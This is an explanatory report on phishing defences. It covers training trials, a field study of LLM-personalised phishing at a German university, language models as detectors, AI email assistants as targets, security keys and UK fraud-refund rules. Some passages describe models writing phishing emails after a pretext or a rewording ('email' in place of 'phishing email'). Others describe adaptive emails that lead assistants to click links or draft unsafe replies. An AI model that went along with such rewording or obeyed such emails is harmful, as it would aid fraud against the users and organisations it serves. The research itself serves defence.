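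Among employees assigned to the interactive exercises, those who completed one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but never finished it. If the exercise caused that difference, getting everyone to finish it could be worthwhile.

But the hospital randomly assigned the type of lesson, while employees chose whether to finish it. Those who answered every question, when they could have closed the page, may have been more careful or less rushed than their colleagues, and might have clicked less often afterwards even without the exercise. This selection effect could make the lesson look effective even if it made no one more careful.

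Ho and colleagues give a reason to think the exercise taught something. If finishing a lesson only showed that someone was careful, people who finished the pages of tips should also have done better later. Instead, each additional page of tips that someone finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. However, finishing an exercise takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so the people who finished the exercise may have been more careful to begin with.

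Comparing whole groups can't show whether finishing the exercise reduces later failures. If a fifth of the people who clicked finished it, and finishing cut their later failures by 19%, failures among everyone offered the exercise would fall by only about 4%. That is too small to detect in this comparison, and the interactive groups did about as well overall as the others. A better test would randomly require some employees to finish the exercise.

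### Training that seemed to make things worse

Two other large experiments also compared trained and untrained staff, and in both the trained staff clicked slightly more.

Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight test emails. Half the employees saw a voluntary training page if they fell for an email. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, 27% more often.

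A false sense of security may explain this. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the page had blocked a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

A simple warning above the email reduced clicks much more. Employees who saw short warnings clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for an equally large group who saw none. The company put these warnings only on test emails, though, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real filter would also put warnings on some legitimate mail, and people might start to ignore them.

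*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Some watched video lectures and took a quiz, some also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until after the test, which was a single email sent to each person.

| Experiment | Employees | Click rate without training | Click rate with training |
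| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Lain and colleagues (2022) | 14,733 | about 5.2% | about 6.1% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The title of the Rozema and Davis paper overstates its evidence. The company had to train nearly everyone by a legal deadline, so the control group had only 462 people. With so few, the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 3.5. This rules out a large benefit, but not one as small as the 1.7 points found at the hospital.

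Tentative evidence also suggests that training helps with the hardest emails. Rozema and Davis rated each email's difficulty on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, based on how many warning signs the email contains and how well it fits the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. Compared with its effect on easy emails, training lowered the click rate on hard ones by 9 to 10 percentage points. But if the company spread the emails evenly, fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard one, so the finding needs to be replicated.

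Many lessons tell people to look for spelling mistakes and odd formatting, which a language model can easily avoid. A criminal who uses a model to turn an email rated easy to spot into one rated hard could raise its success rate by more than training lowered it in any of these experiments. The German university experiment, described next, tested AI-personalised messages.

### A reminder may work as well as a lesson

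Training helped at the hospital, which is surprising if most people close the lesson within seconds. A follow-up experiment by Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, suggests an explanation. They sent three test emails over about six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of the people who fell for one saw the usual lesson. Others got only an email the next morning, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. A control group received neither.

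Among people who fell for at least one email, 15.0% of the control group clicked on all three, compared with 12.6% of those who got the lesson and 6.6% of those who got the warning. Fewer people submitted details to all three fake sites: ten in the control group, one who got the lesson and two who got the warning.

Lain and colleagues concluded that training works mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. But the warning also went to the employee's manager, so embarrassment may have played a part. If the reminder wears off, that would help explain why the results differ so much. The Swiss employees got their tests a few weeks apart, while those in the 2022 experiment got eight tests over 15 months and may have forgotten one before the next arrived.

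Several attempts to improve the training made no clear difference. Delivering the lesson the next day, when people might be less busy, worked about as well as delivering it immediately. Boxes of chocolates for employees who reported a test email didn't improve results, and neither did mandatory lessons for people who had failed twice.

### Who keeps clicking?

Employers often list "repeat clickers" and give them more training. In *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues examined whether that makes sense, using records of 17 test campaigns among 19,341 staff at an American university. People who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't.

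The gap has two possible explanations. Some people may always be more likely to click, perhaps because their job involves opening documents from strangers. Or clicking may change people, because someone who clicks and sees only a friendly lesson may conclude that clicking is harmless.

Hydari and colleagues used two statistical adjustments to separate these explanations. One accounts for each person's earlier clicks and reports, which affect both whether they click now and what they do next. The other accounts for lasting differences between people, using information such as their job and whether they clicked on their first test. Without either adjustment, a click seemed to raise the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. With only the second, the figure was 1.4 points, and with both it was 7.1. The researchers treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper limits of the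 true effect.

According to the study, lasting differences may account for 85% to 90% of the apparent effect of an earlier click, but that estimate relies on the lower limit. At the upper limit, the two adjustments together remove only about 40% of that effect. Lasting differences clearly matter, but the study doesn't show exactly how much.

It also doesn't show that lessons backfire. Everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so the 1.4 to 7.1 points don't separate any effect of the lesson from any effect of the click. People might have clicked even more often without the lesson.

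The design of the page may matter. The increase almost disappeared, falling to 0.1 points, when the page included both an explanation of the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and a call to report suspicious messages. This is the best lead on improving lessons, but the university didn't assign the designs at random, so something else about those campaigns could explain the result. Getting people to read for longer doesn't look promising, since those who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within 10.

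If most repeat clicking comes from lasting differences between employees, employers should give repeat clickers better technical protection or change how they work. For example, a recruiter who must open attachments from strangers can't follow advice to avoid them.

### Studies that find large gains

Some studies report much better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed about 1,300 employees at 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short lesson before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

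The 2022 experiment tested only voluntary lessons, so mandatory ones may have helped. But Tóth and colleagues describe no untrained group, and failure rates for their emails ranged from 0% to 36%. A different mix of emails could have halved the overall failure rate even if the employees had not changed.

They also report that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, which they treat as evidence that immediate feedback works, but this result would be unsurprising even without feedback. On average, people fell for 5.1% of the emails. Someone with that chance of falling for each email would get through five more without a second failure 77% of the time.

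KnowBe4, which sells training, reports even larger improvements. According to ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working*, about a third of employees fail at first, and 19% do after three months of training. Such figures have the same weakness unless an untrained group gets the same emails. Employers can also lower their failure rates by choosing easier tests, as Rozema and Davis point out, and a security manager with a target to meet has a reason to do so.

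### Employees as an alarm system

An employee who reports a phishing email can protect colleagues, even if some of them have already clicked. The company in the 2022 experiment added a report button to its email program. About 10% of the reports of test emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. The security team could then delete the email from other inboxes and block the link.

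Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports of real attacks revealed 252 large phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails that had all got past the company's filter. This is a direct benefit that click rates on test emails can't measure.

False alarms were common but took little work to handle. Apart from the test emails, participants and other staff with the reporting button reported 7,191 messages, and almost half were harmless. Software sorted most of them, which left the security team with about 1.5 decisions a day.

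Of the 17 test emails in the Rozema and Davis study that were both clicked and reported, only 9 were reported before anyone clicked. The researchers call this early reporting "inoculation", a term that propaganda researchers use for something else, discussed in a later section. Training didn't clearly increase reporting. 9.7% of trained employees reported the email, compared with 8.9% of untrained ones. An easy-to-find report button and a security team that responds quickly may matter more than a course.

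This defence works best against bulk phishing, because when an email goes to only one person, no colleague can warn them about it. If a model words every copy of a bulk email differently, the security team will have to find the other copies through a shared link or sender.

### What 1.7 points is worth

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 employees and its training works as well as the hospital's. If a phishing email reaches all of them, training reduces the number who click from about 1,376 to 1,204. But if a single click is enough to let an attacker in, the organisation is just as exposed as before.

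Sending the email to fewer people doesn't change this much. If each person decides independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is:

1 − (1 − click rate)ⁿ

where n is the number of people who receive the email.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one click, untrained | Chance of at least one click, trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 77% | 72% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
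| 10,000 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

The organisation would need a click rate of about 0.007%, or one person in 14,000, to have even a 50% chance that none of 10,000 people click. No training in these studies brought the click rate close to that.

The gain is worth more when each click adds to the damage. If criminals use stolen passwords to redirect employees' salaries one at a time, 172 fewer clicks could prevent up to 172 thefts. Embedded lessons also take little time. If each of the 1,204 people who click spends a minute on the lesson, at an assumed $40 an hour, the lessons cost about $800 in working time, or less than $5 for each click avoided. The software and the security team's time would add to that, and some staff might resent the training, but the price could still be reasonable.

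An annual course is harder to justify as a defence against phishing. One hour for each of 10,000 employees would cost $400,000 at the same wage, and the hospital experiment found no sign that a recent course reduced clicking. An employer may still need the course to comply with the law or to teach other security rules, but could shorten it.

Ho and colleagues think organisations with limited money would do better to spend it on technical measures. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* names two: a second proof of identity at login, and password managers that fill in a password only on the right website. A later section covers security keys, the strongest form of second proof.

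Neither measure would stop the fake notice from the timber supplier, which asks for no password. These experiments mostly counted clicks and submitted passwords, so they don't show whether training would help against it. Lain and colleagues had planned to include a test email posing as a chief executive in their 2022 experiment, but the company cancelled that email after it confused staff. For the building firm, it may be more useful to teach the clerk one habit, confirming any change of bank details by phoning the real supplier.

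## An AI-written phishing campaign tested at a German university

In most of those workplace experiments, many employees received the same test email. A language model can write a different one for each person, which used to take a criminal several minutes per victim. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) measured how this personalization affects click rates among staff at TU Braunschweig, a technical university in northern Germany. They ran the models themselves, tested the emails on the university's filter and counted the clicks, so the experiment provides evidence about the model, the channel and the recipient.

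### Four kinds of email

The researchers started with 7,741 staff and found public information online about 4,010 of them. They sent 3,310 of these people an email that AI had tailored to them. Software searched the web for each person's address, one model condensed the results into a profile, and another wrote a short message with a link. The typical message invited the recipient to a conference, a seminar or a research collaboration. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed only four.

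A senior researcher who knew phishing well did the same job by hand for another 100 people, chosen at random from those with a public profile. The researcher spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each person. Everyone else got either a generic human-written email asking staff to change their password for the university's file-sharing service or a generic AI-written invitation to a survey about internal communication.

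According to the paper, 10.0% clicked on the AI-personalised emails, compared with 3.7% for the generic AI email and 4.1% for the generic human one. The emails personalised by hand had the highest click rate, at 24.2%.

Searching and computing cost about $120 for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. At that price, each of the 330 clicks on AI-personalised emails cost about 30 cents. If the senior researcher's time is worth $40 an hour, each click on a handmade email cost about $19.

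### How much did personalisation add?

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives a factor of 2.4. The 2.74 figure counts the handmade emails together with the AI ones, while 2.4 matches a comparison of the AI-personalised emails with the generic human one.

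Neither is a fair estimate of what AI personalisation added. One small problem is that the AI-personalised rate of 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the generic rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it is 10.4%.

The bigger problem is that about 85% of the generic emails delivered went to people with no public profile, who could not have received a personalised one. These people may have different jobs or use their email less. More of the emails sent to them also failed to arrive, so some of the accounts may have been dormant. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who had a public profile, and the paper's appendix gives the results for this group separately.

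| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicks | Share of delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised by AI | With a profile | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | With a profile | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | With a profile | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by AI | Without | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by a human | With a profile | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by a human | Without | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

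(The appendix prints 6.0% and 4.7% for the two generic groups with a profile, which are shares of emails sent.)

Together, the two generic groups with a profile clicked on 5.9% of the emails they received. AI personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.25 to 2.5. Compared with the generic AI email alone, the factor is 1.5, and chance could explain that difference.

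Even the figure of 1.8 may not be entirely due to personal details, because the emails also differed in subject. A conference invitation might attract more clicks than a password reset whether or not it mentions the reader's work. The choice of email made a large difference in the hospital experiment, and the Braunschweig experiment included only two generic emails. It is good evidence that cheap, automated emails can beat ordinary phishing templates, but weaker evidence about why they do.

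### More information, fewer clicks

The people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click. Among those with short or medium-length profiles, 12.4% clicked on the AI-personalised email, about twice the 6.0% who clicked on a generic one. Among those with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on the personalised email and 5.5% on the generic one, so personalisation made almost no difference.

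Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased the details in long profiles until the emails no longer felt personal. But the differences they measured are small. The median email reused 17% of the profile's words in the group with the longest profiles and 18% in the other two groups. Another possibility is that people with a large web presence, such as professors, get so many conference invitations that they ignore most of them.

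Mistakes may also have played a part. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers rate AI-written phishing emails that used up to four levels of detail about their workplace, job, tasks and coworkers. Each extra level raised the average rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that a worker said they would click by 28%. Workers found a message more convincing when the details fitted their work and became suspicious when details were wrong or vague.

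The workers in that survey had supplied their own details, so most of the details were presumably correct. The Braunschweig models had to find details on web pages and sometimes confused people with similar names, so a longer profile could lead to more errors in an email. The survey can't confirm this, because its participants knew that the emails were fake and only said what they would do.

### No developer in a position to refuse

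The researchers generated the personalised emails with small open-weight models on hardware they controlled. No company saw the requests, so none could refuse them or close an account.

Before the campaign, the researchers used a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write example phishing emails to invented people, then trained their local model on them. GPT-4o also wrote the generic survey invitation, after they explained that it was for phishing awareness training. A criminal could have given the same explanation, and a ban would have come too late if the local model had already been trained on the examples.

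The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026, when the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. The handmade emails suggest how many more clicks a better model might get, since their author worked from the same kind of material and used the same invented senders. If a model had matched their 24.2% click rate, the campaign would have drawn about 770 clicks instead of 330. That rate is rough because it comes from 99 emails by one author, and the true rate for such emails could be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

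### One flagged email in 3,949

The university put the sending server on its filter's list of approved senders, so the live campaign bypassed the filter. This is not a serious flaw, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on their attacks.

The test was harder for the filter than some real campaigns would be, because the links led to a harmless training page and there was no fake login page to detect. The researchers reused a small set of invented senders, and noted that the names would have been a reliable signal once someone spotted the pattern. A security team could then have blocked the remaining emails. But the university had told staff to delete anything suspicious, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly employee reports would have exposed the campaign.

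### Staff who knew a test was coming

A week before the first phishing email, the university told all staff that an exercise was coming, gave them training materials and asked them not to click on suspicious links. One in ten recipients of an AI-personalised email clicked on the link in it.

Every group got the warning, so the experiment can't show how many more would have clicked without it. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people without a warning clicked more often, and they reasonably treat their own rates as a lower bound for unsuspecting staff, though the rates measure only clicks.

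Among the few people who answered the follow-up survey, those who had received AI-personalised emails reported feeling little pressure to click. If that is typical, advice to watch for urgent demands would be of limited use against such emails.

### Why another experiment found 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found a much higher click rate. They divided 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups. In the first group, 12% clicked on an adapted scam email. In the others, 54% clicked on an email by human experts, 54% on fully automated AI emails, and 56% on AI emails that a human had checked and sometimes edited.

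Much of the gap probably comes from what people expected. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up for a $5 gift card or donation, described their field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they had a reason to open a message about a suitable research project. Braunschweig's staff had not volunteered and were watching for phishing. Heiding and colleagues also used much more capable commercial models, which refused to write a "phishing email" but usually complied when asked for an "email". With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from 35% to 71%.

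The two experiments' results also seem to conflict on whether AI can match a human expert, but the experts in the smaller study wrote one email for their whole group, while the Braunschweig researcher wrote a separate one for each person. The Braunschweig comparison is therefore the better test of skill at personalisation, and the human won it easily, though against weaker models.

Heiding and colleagues did not ask for their emails to be exempted from filtering. In trial runs, email providers blocked several of the ordinary scam emails, and the researchers had to tone down their wording. The providers blocked none of the AI-written emails. This supports the Braunschweig finding that ordinary filters have difficulty blocking AI-written phishing.

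### Language models as phishing detectors

The same study tested whether a language model could detect phishing better than a filter. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was, and counted a score of 50% or more as a detection. Claude caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails. It caught all 51 of the AI-written emails from the experiment, while GPT-4o caught 15% of them. Claude did worst on everyday phishing from public collections, catching 81%.

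Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so few emails, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 18%. If the rate were 5% and 1% of all email were phishing, then out of 10,000 emails the model would catch 97 of the 100 phishing emails and block 495 legitimate ones. The test shows that a language model can recognise these attacks, but it doesn't show that an organisation could let one block email on its own.

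Cost is a smaller obstacle. Heiding and colleagues put the price of screening 1,000 emails with newer models at $3 to $9, or less than a cent per email, but the defender also has to pay to screen legitimate mail. If 1% of email is phishing, screening costs 34 to 89 cents per phishing email, while an attacker pays three cents to personalise one.

### When an AI assistant reads the email

Some people now let an AI assistant sort their email, answer it or follow its links, which makes the assistant part of the target. How well it detects phishing depends heavily on its system prompt, the standing instructions it is given. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models with 10 sets of instructions on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all synthetic. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first and 97% when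 they put efficiency first.

With the security-first instructions, the models on average let through 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate email. A more specific rule, to check whether the link's domain matched the sender's, seemed to work much better. With it, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate email.

An attacker can easily defeat the rule, though, by registering one domain and using it for both the sender address and the links. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell to 30.1% on 73 emails of this kind. The Braunschweig emails also linked to the invented sender's own domain, so the rule would have made them look more legitimate. In a separate test, the rule led GPT-4o-mini to block 72% of 100 legitimate emails that linked to a domain other than the sender's, as a colleague's message might link to a shared document.

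Litvak then told the models that matching domains were not proof of honesty. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate on the 73 emails rose to 76.7%, and the model blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. With the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail. An organisation therefore has to test the model and the instructions together, on mail that resembles its own.

Newer assistants also vary widely. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six of them on old phishing emails from public collections, and all six caught every one. The researchers then had software revise its phishing emails based on the assistants' responses. When they tried the resulting approach on nine further assistants, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and went along with more than 45% of the requests, for example by clicking a link or drafting an unsafe reply. Others resisted well, and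 Claude Sonnet 5 caught every adapted email in the main comparison.

The emails that worked best tended to read like the next step in a task already under way. When Tan and colleagues used appeals to authority and urgency instead, the two assistants they retested caught every email. The batches were small and the assistants acted only in a simulation, but the results suggest that an assistant should not be judged by how it handles old phishing emails.

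### What would have prevented the clicks?

The table uses the Braunschweig numbers to estimate roughly what each defence might have achieved against the 330 clicks on AI-personalised emails. It assumes that each defence acts alone and, except in the last row, that the attacker doesn't adapt.

| Change | Clicks prevented | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using the university's existing filter | 0 | It flagged 1 of 3,949 emails |
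| A filter that catches 15% | 50 | GPT-4o on the emails sent by Heiding and colleagues |
| A filter that catches 97% | about 320 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all phishing in the same study |
| Better training | 41 to 54 | The hospital's 1.7-point gain |
| AI personalisation becomes too expensive | 144 | The attacker sends generic emails instead |

A much better filter would have prevented the most clicks by far, but with an error rate of 1% it would also block about 1,550 legitimate emails a day, if each of the 7,741 employees gets 20. It could block fewer legitimate emails by adding a warning to doubtful messages instead, but some people would still click.

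Training would prevent an estimated 54 clicks if it cut the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, as it did at the hospital, or 41 if it cut the rate by the same proportion as it did there. Both estimates may be too high because Braunschweig already ran regular phishing exercises.

A higher model price would have given an attacker no reason to switch to generic emails until the cost of each personalised email rose from three cents to more than 14. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, a typical rate borrowed from online marketing, and that each payoff is worth $136, which makes a click worth about $3.20. Generic emails, with a click rate of 5.9%, would have drawn 186 clicks from the same people. Personalisation therefore brought in 144 extra clicks worth about $460, or 14 cents per email sent. The threshold is very uncertain, ranging from about 4 to 47 cents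 across the study's low and high payoff rates.

The 144 clicks are also about the most that perfect refusals could have prevented, because a criminal can write a generic password-reset email without AI. The benefit could be smaller still, because a scam centre with enough skilled, low-paid workers might manage to personalise all 3,310 emails by hand. That would take about 390 hours, and handmade emails drew more than twice as many clicks.

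Better models would increase the number of clicks. If people clicked on AI-written emails as often as handmade ones, a filter would need to stop 57% of them to bring the total back down to 330 clicks. A filter that stopped 97% would still leave more than 20 clicks, and an attacker may need only one of the people who clicked to enter a password.

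## Protecting accounts and money when people are deceived

An employee who types a password into a fake page may still lose nothing if logging in also requires something the criminal can't copy. A clerk who believes a false invoice can't lose the firm's money if the firm checks new bank details before it pays. These measures limit the harm even if nobody spots the lie. They are a form of hardening, which means making a target less likely to be deceived, or less harmed when deceived.

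### Why a security key won't answer a fake site

Many services ask for a second proof of identity, often a code sent by text message. This stops a criminal who has only the password, but the criminal can ask for the code too. Suppose a customer of Northgate, the invented bank, follows a link to a copy of its login page at northgate-login.example. The customer enters a password, which the criminal's software immediately enters on the bank's real site. The bank texts the customer a code, the customer types it into the fake page, and the software passes that on as well. The code confirms that the customer has the right phone, but the bank can't tell from it which page the customer typed it into.

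A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey is the same kind of credential in a phone, a computer or a password manager, and the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Both work like this:

1. When the customer registers, the device creates a pair of linked keys for northgate.example. It keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one.
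2. At each login, the bank sends a fresh random number.
3. The browser tells the device which domain the page came from. The device looks for a private key for that domain and uses it to sign the random number together with the domain.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

On the fake page, the browser reports northgate-login.example. The device has no key for that domain, so it sends nothing. The criminal can't get round this by relaying the bank's random number, because the bank would reject a signature for the wrong domain. Even a customer who finds the page completely convincing therefore can't give the login away.

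### What Google measured in 2018

In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) examined how often hijackers got past Google's second login checks. Their data from early 2018 include 50,867 checks faced by phishers and 453 faced by attackers targeting a particular victim. The margins in the table are 95% intervals, in percentage points.

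| Second check | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security key | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 |
| Tapping "yes" on a phone prompt | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Code by text message | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 94% (±7) | Too few to measure |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 92% (±3) | Too few to measure |
| Giving the phone number on file | 26% (±1) | 50% (±20) |
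| Giving the last login location | 10% (±2) | Too few to measure |

The 100% result for security keys is the least certain of the phishing figures. Its margin of error of 28 points suggests only about a dozen attempts, so the way keys work is a better reason to trust them than this result. The phone prompt probably did better than the text code because it shows where the login is coming from, which gives the account owner a chance to refuse.

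The figures for codes and prompts probably overstate how well these checks work today. Phishers skipped 38% of the text codes and 45% of the prompts, and the study counts each skipped check as an attempt stopped. Criminals can now buy ready-made software that relays codes, so fewer of them would need to skip. Google also used the strongest check each account allowed rather than assigning checks at random, and people who had registered a phone may have differed from those who hadn't.

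Even a defence that blocks 96% of attacks leaves a large organisation exposed. In the earlier training example, 1,204 of 10,000 trained employees clicked. If half of them entered a password, the attacker would get into about 24 accounts if the organisation used text codes, or 6 if it used phone prompts. At the rates for targeted attacks, the attacker would get into about 144 accounts with text codes, or 60 with phone prompts.

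Stronger checks also stop honest users. When Google tried them on people logging in from familiar devices, only 35% passed the phone prompt and 45% passed the text code. A skip button appeared after five seconds, so real failure rates should be lower, but Google (2019) reported that 38% of users had no access to their phone when challenged. Among people who had turned on two-step login, 67% passed a check that asked for a security key, compared with 82% for a text code. Almost everyone who tried to use a key succeeded, so the failures came from people who gave up or chose another method, perhaps because they didn't have the key with them. Over 97% of users who faced a check got into their account within a short time.

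Passkeys remove much of this trouble because people can use their existing phone or laptop as the key. By late 2024, people had used passkeys on more than 800 million Google accounts, and in May 2025 Microsoft began setting up new consumer accounts without a password by default. But many accounts with a passkey still accept a password and a code, so a scammer can use a fake site to tell customers that passkeys aren't working and ask for the password and code instead.

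Criminals can also get around keys by persuading a help desk to reset the account, infecting the computer and copying the file that keeps the user logged in, or talking the user into approving access for the criminal's own app on the real site. A company gets the full benefit of keys only if it also switches off weaker logins and makes account recovery strict. An employee who loses a key may then be locked out for a day.

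### Fifteen transfers after a video call

A login check would not have stopped the fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, because an employee made the transfers. In January 2024, the employee, who worked in the Hong Kong office, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The fraud was discovered about a week after the first contact, when the employee checked with head office.

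Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the video from public footage, and that the fake colleagues gave instructions without holding a real conversation. An unexpected question might therefore have exposed them. For future calls, a check that doesn't depend on how the caller looks or sounds is safer, because a fake caller can answer questions while software imitates a face and voice live.

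| Procedure | Likely effect in the Arup case | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call the executive back on a number already on file | Exposes the fraud before the first transfer | A few minutes for each unusual request |
| Require a second approver | Stops it only if that person checks independently, without relying on the video call | A second person's time on every large payment |
| Hold first payments to new accounts for a day | Stops it only if somebody uses the day to check | Late payments to honest suppliers |

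The call-back is the best of the three because it uses a route the criminal didn't choose. A criminal with a cloned voice can ring the employee, and can even make the right number appear, but can't easily answer the real executive's phone. Suppose a large company receives 2,000 requests a year to pay a new account or change a supplier's bank details, and each call takes ten minutes at $40 an hour. The calls would cost about $13,000 a year, which preventing one $25 million loss every 1,900 years would cover. For the building firm in the earlier example, 50 calls a year would cost $333, and preventing one $40,000 loss every 120 years would cover that.

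The harder part is getting a junior employee to call an executive who has just demanded secrecy. The company has to require the call for every such request, including the chief executive's, so that calling is routine and doesn't look like an accusation.

Banks can add their own checks. British banks compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account, which would warn the building firm's clerk if the timber supplier's "new account" belonged to a stranger. Since October 2024, they have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they reasonably suspect fraud.

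Sometimes a person has to step in to stop a payment. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association, describes a scheme that trains branch staff to call the police when a customer seems to be acting under a criminal's influence. In one case, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to the branch after the roofers demanded another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and, by the industry's estimate, saved £58.8 million, or about £4,900 a call. The scheme can't help customers who transfer money alone on their phones.

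### Britain makes the payment firms repay

Banks have more reason to make these checks if they bear the loss. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster deceives the victim into sending the money. For years, whether British victims got their money back depended largely on where they banked. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that in 2023, firms that had signed a voluntary code repaid 68% of their customers' losses. Other firms, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, repaid 17%.

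Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required nearly all payment firms to repay customers who are tricked into sending money. The sending firm must usually refund the customer within five business days, and the firm that received the money owes it half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, so a customer tricked out of £10,000 gets back at least £9,900. The rule covers individuals, charities with an annual income under £1 million and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim. Someone tricked out of £200,000 could therefore lose £115,000, though some banks choose to pay more.

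A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly careless, for example by ignoring a specific warning, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. Victims must normally claim within 13 months. The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes about shoddy goods. It wouldn't have covered a company of Arup's size, and it would cover the building firm only if it had fewer than ten staff.

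These exceptions explain why two very different repayment rates have been published. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that firms accepted as eligible. Frontier Economics counted all the APP fraud in its data and found a lower rate of 65%, up from 54% before the rule. The rate ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, partly because firms record claims differently.

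### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The economic case for such a rule comes from the least-cost-avoider principle, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Under this principle, the law should put a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because that party will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm.

Suppose a scam causes an average loss of £100. Customers could avoid it only with £150 worth of time and worry, while a bank could stop it for £60. If customers bear the loss, they will sensibly accept it. If the bank bears the loss, it will spend the £60 and society will be £40 better off.

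Splitting the loss weakens that incentive. A bank that bears only £50 of the £100 loss won't spend £60 to prevent it. The split makes more sense when both firms can help prevent the fraud. The sending bank can see that a customer who never makes large transfers is about to make one. The receiving bank can see that money from strangers is entering a month-old account and leaving within minutes. Before the rule, receiving firms generally repaid nothing, so bearing half the loss was a large increase for them.

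### Did fraud fall?

The two main sources seem to contradict each other.

| What the source counted | Comparison | Change in losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scams over the main instant-payment system, by date of payment (Frontier Economics) | First year of the rule with 2023 | Down 21%, or £73 million a year |
| All APP fraud, by date the claim closed (UK Finance) | 2025 with 2024 | Up 19% |
| All APP fraud, by date the claim closed (UK Finance) | First half of 2026 with first half of 2025 | Up 22%, to £316 million |

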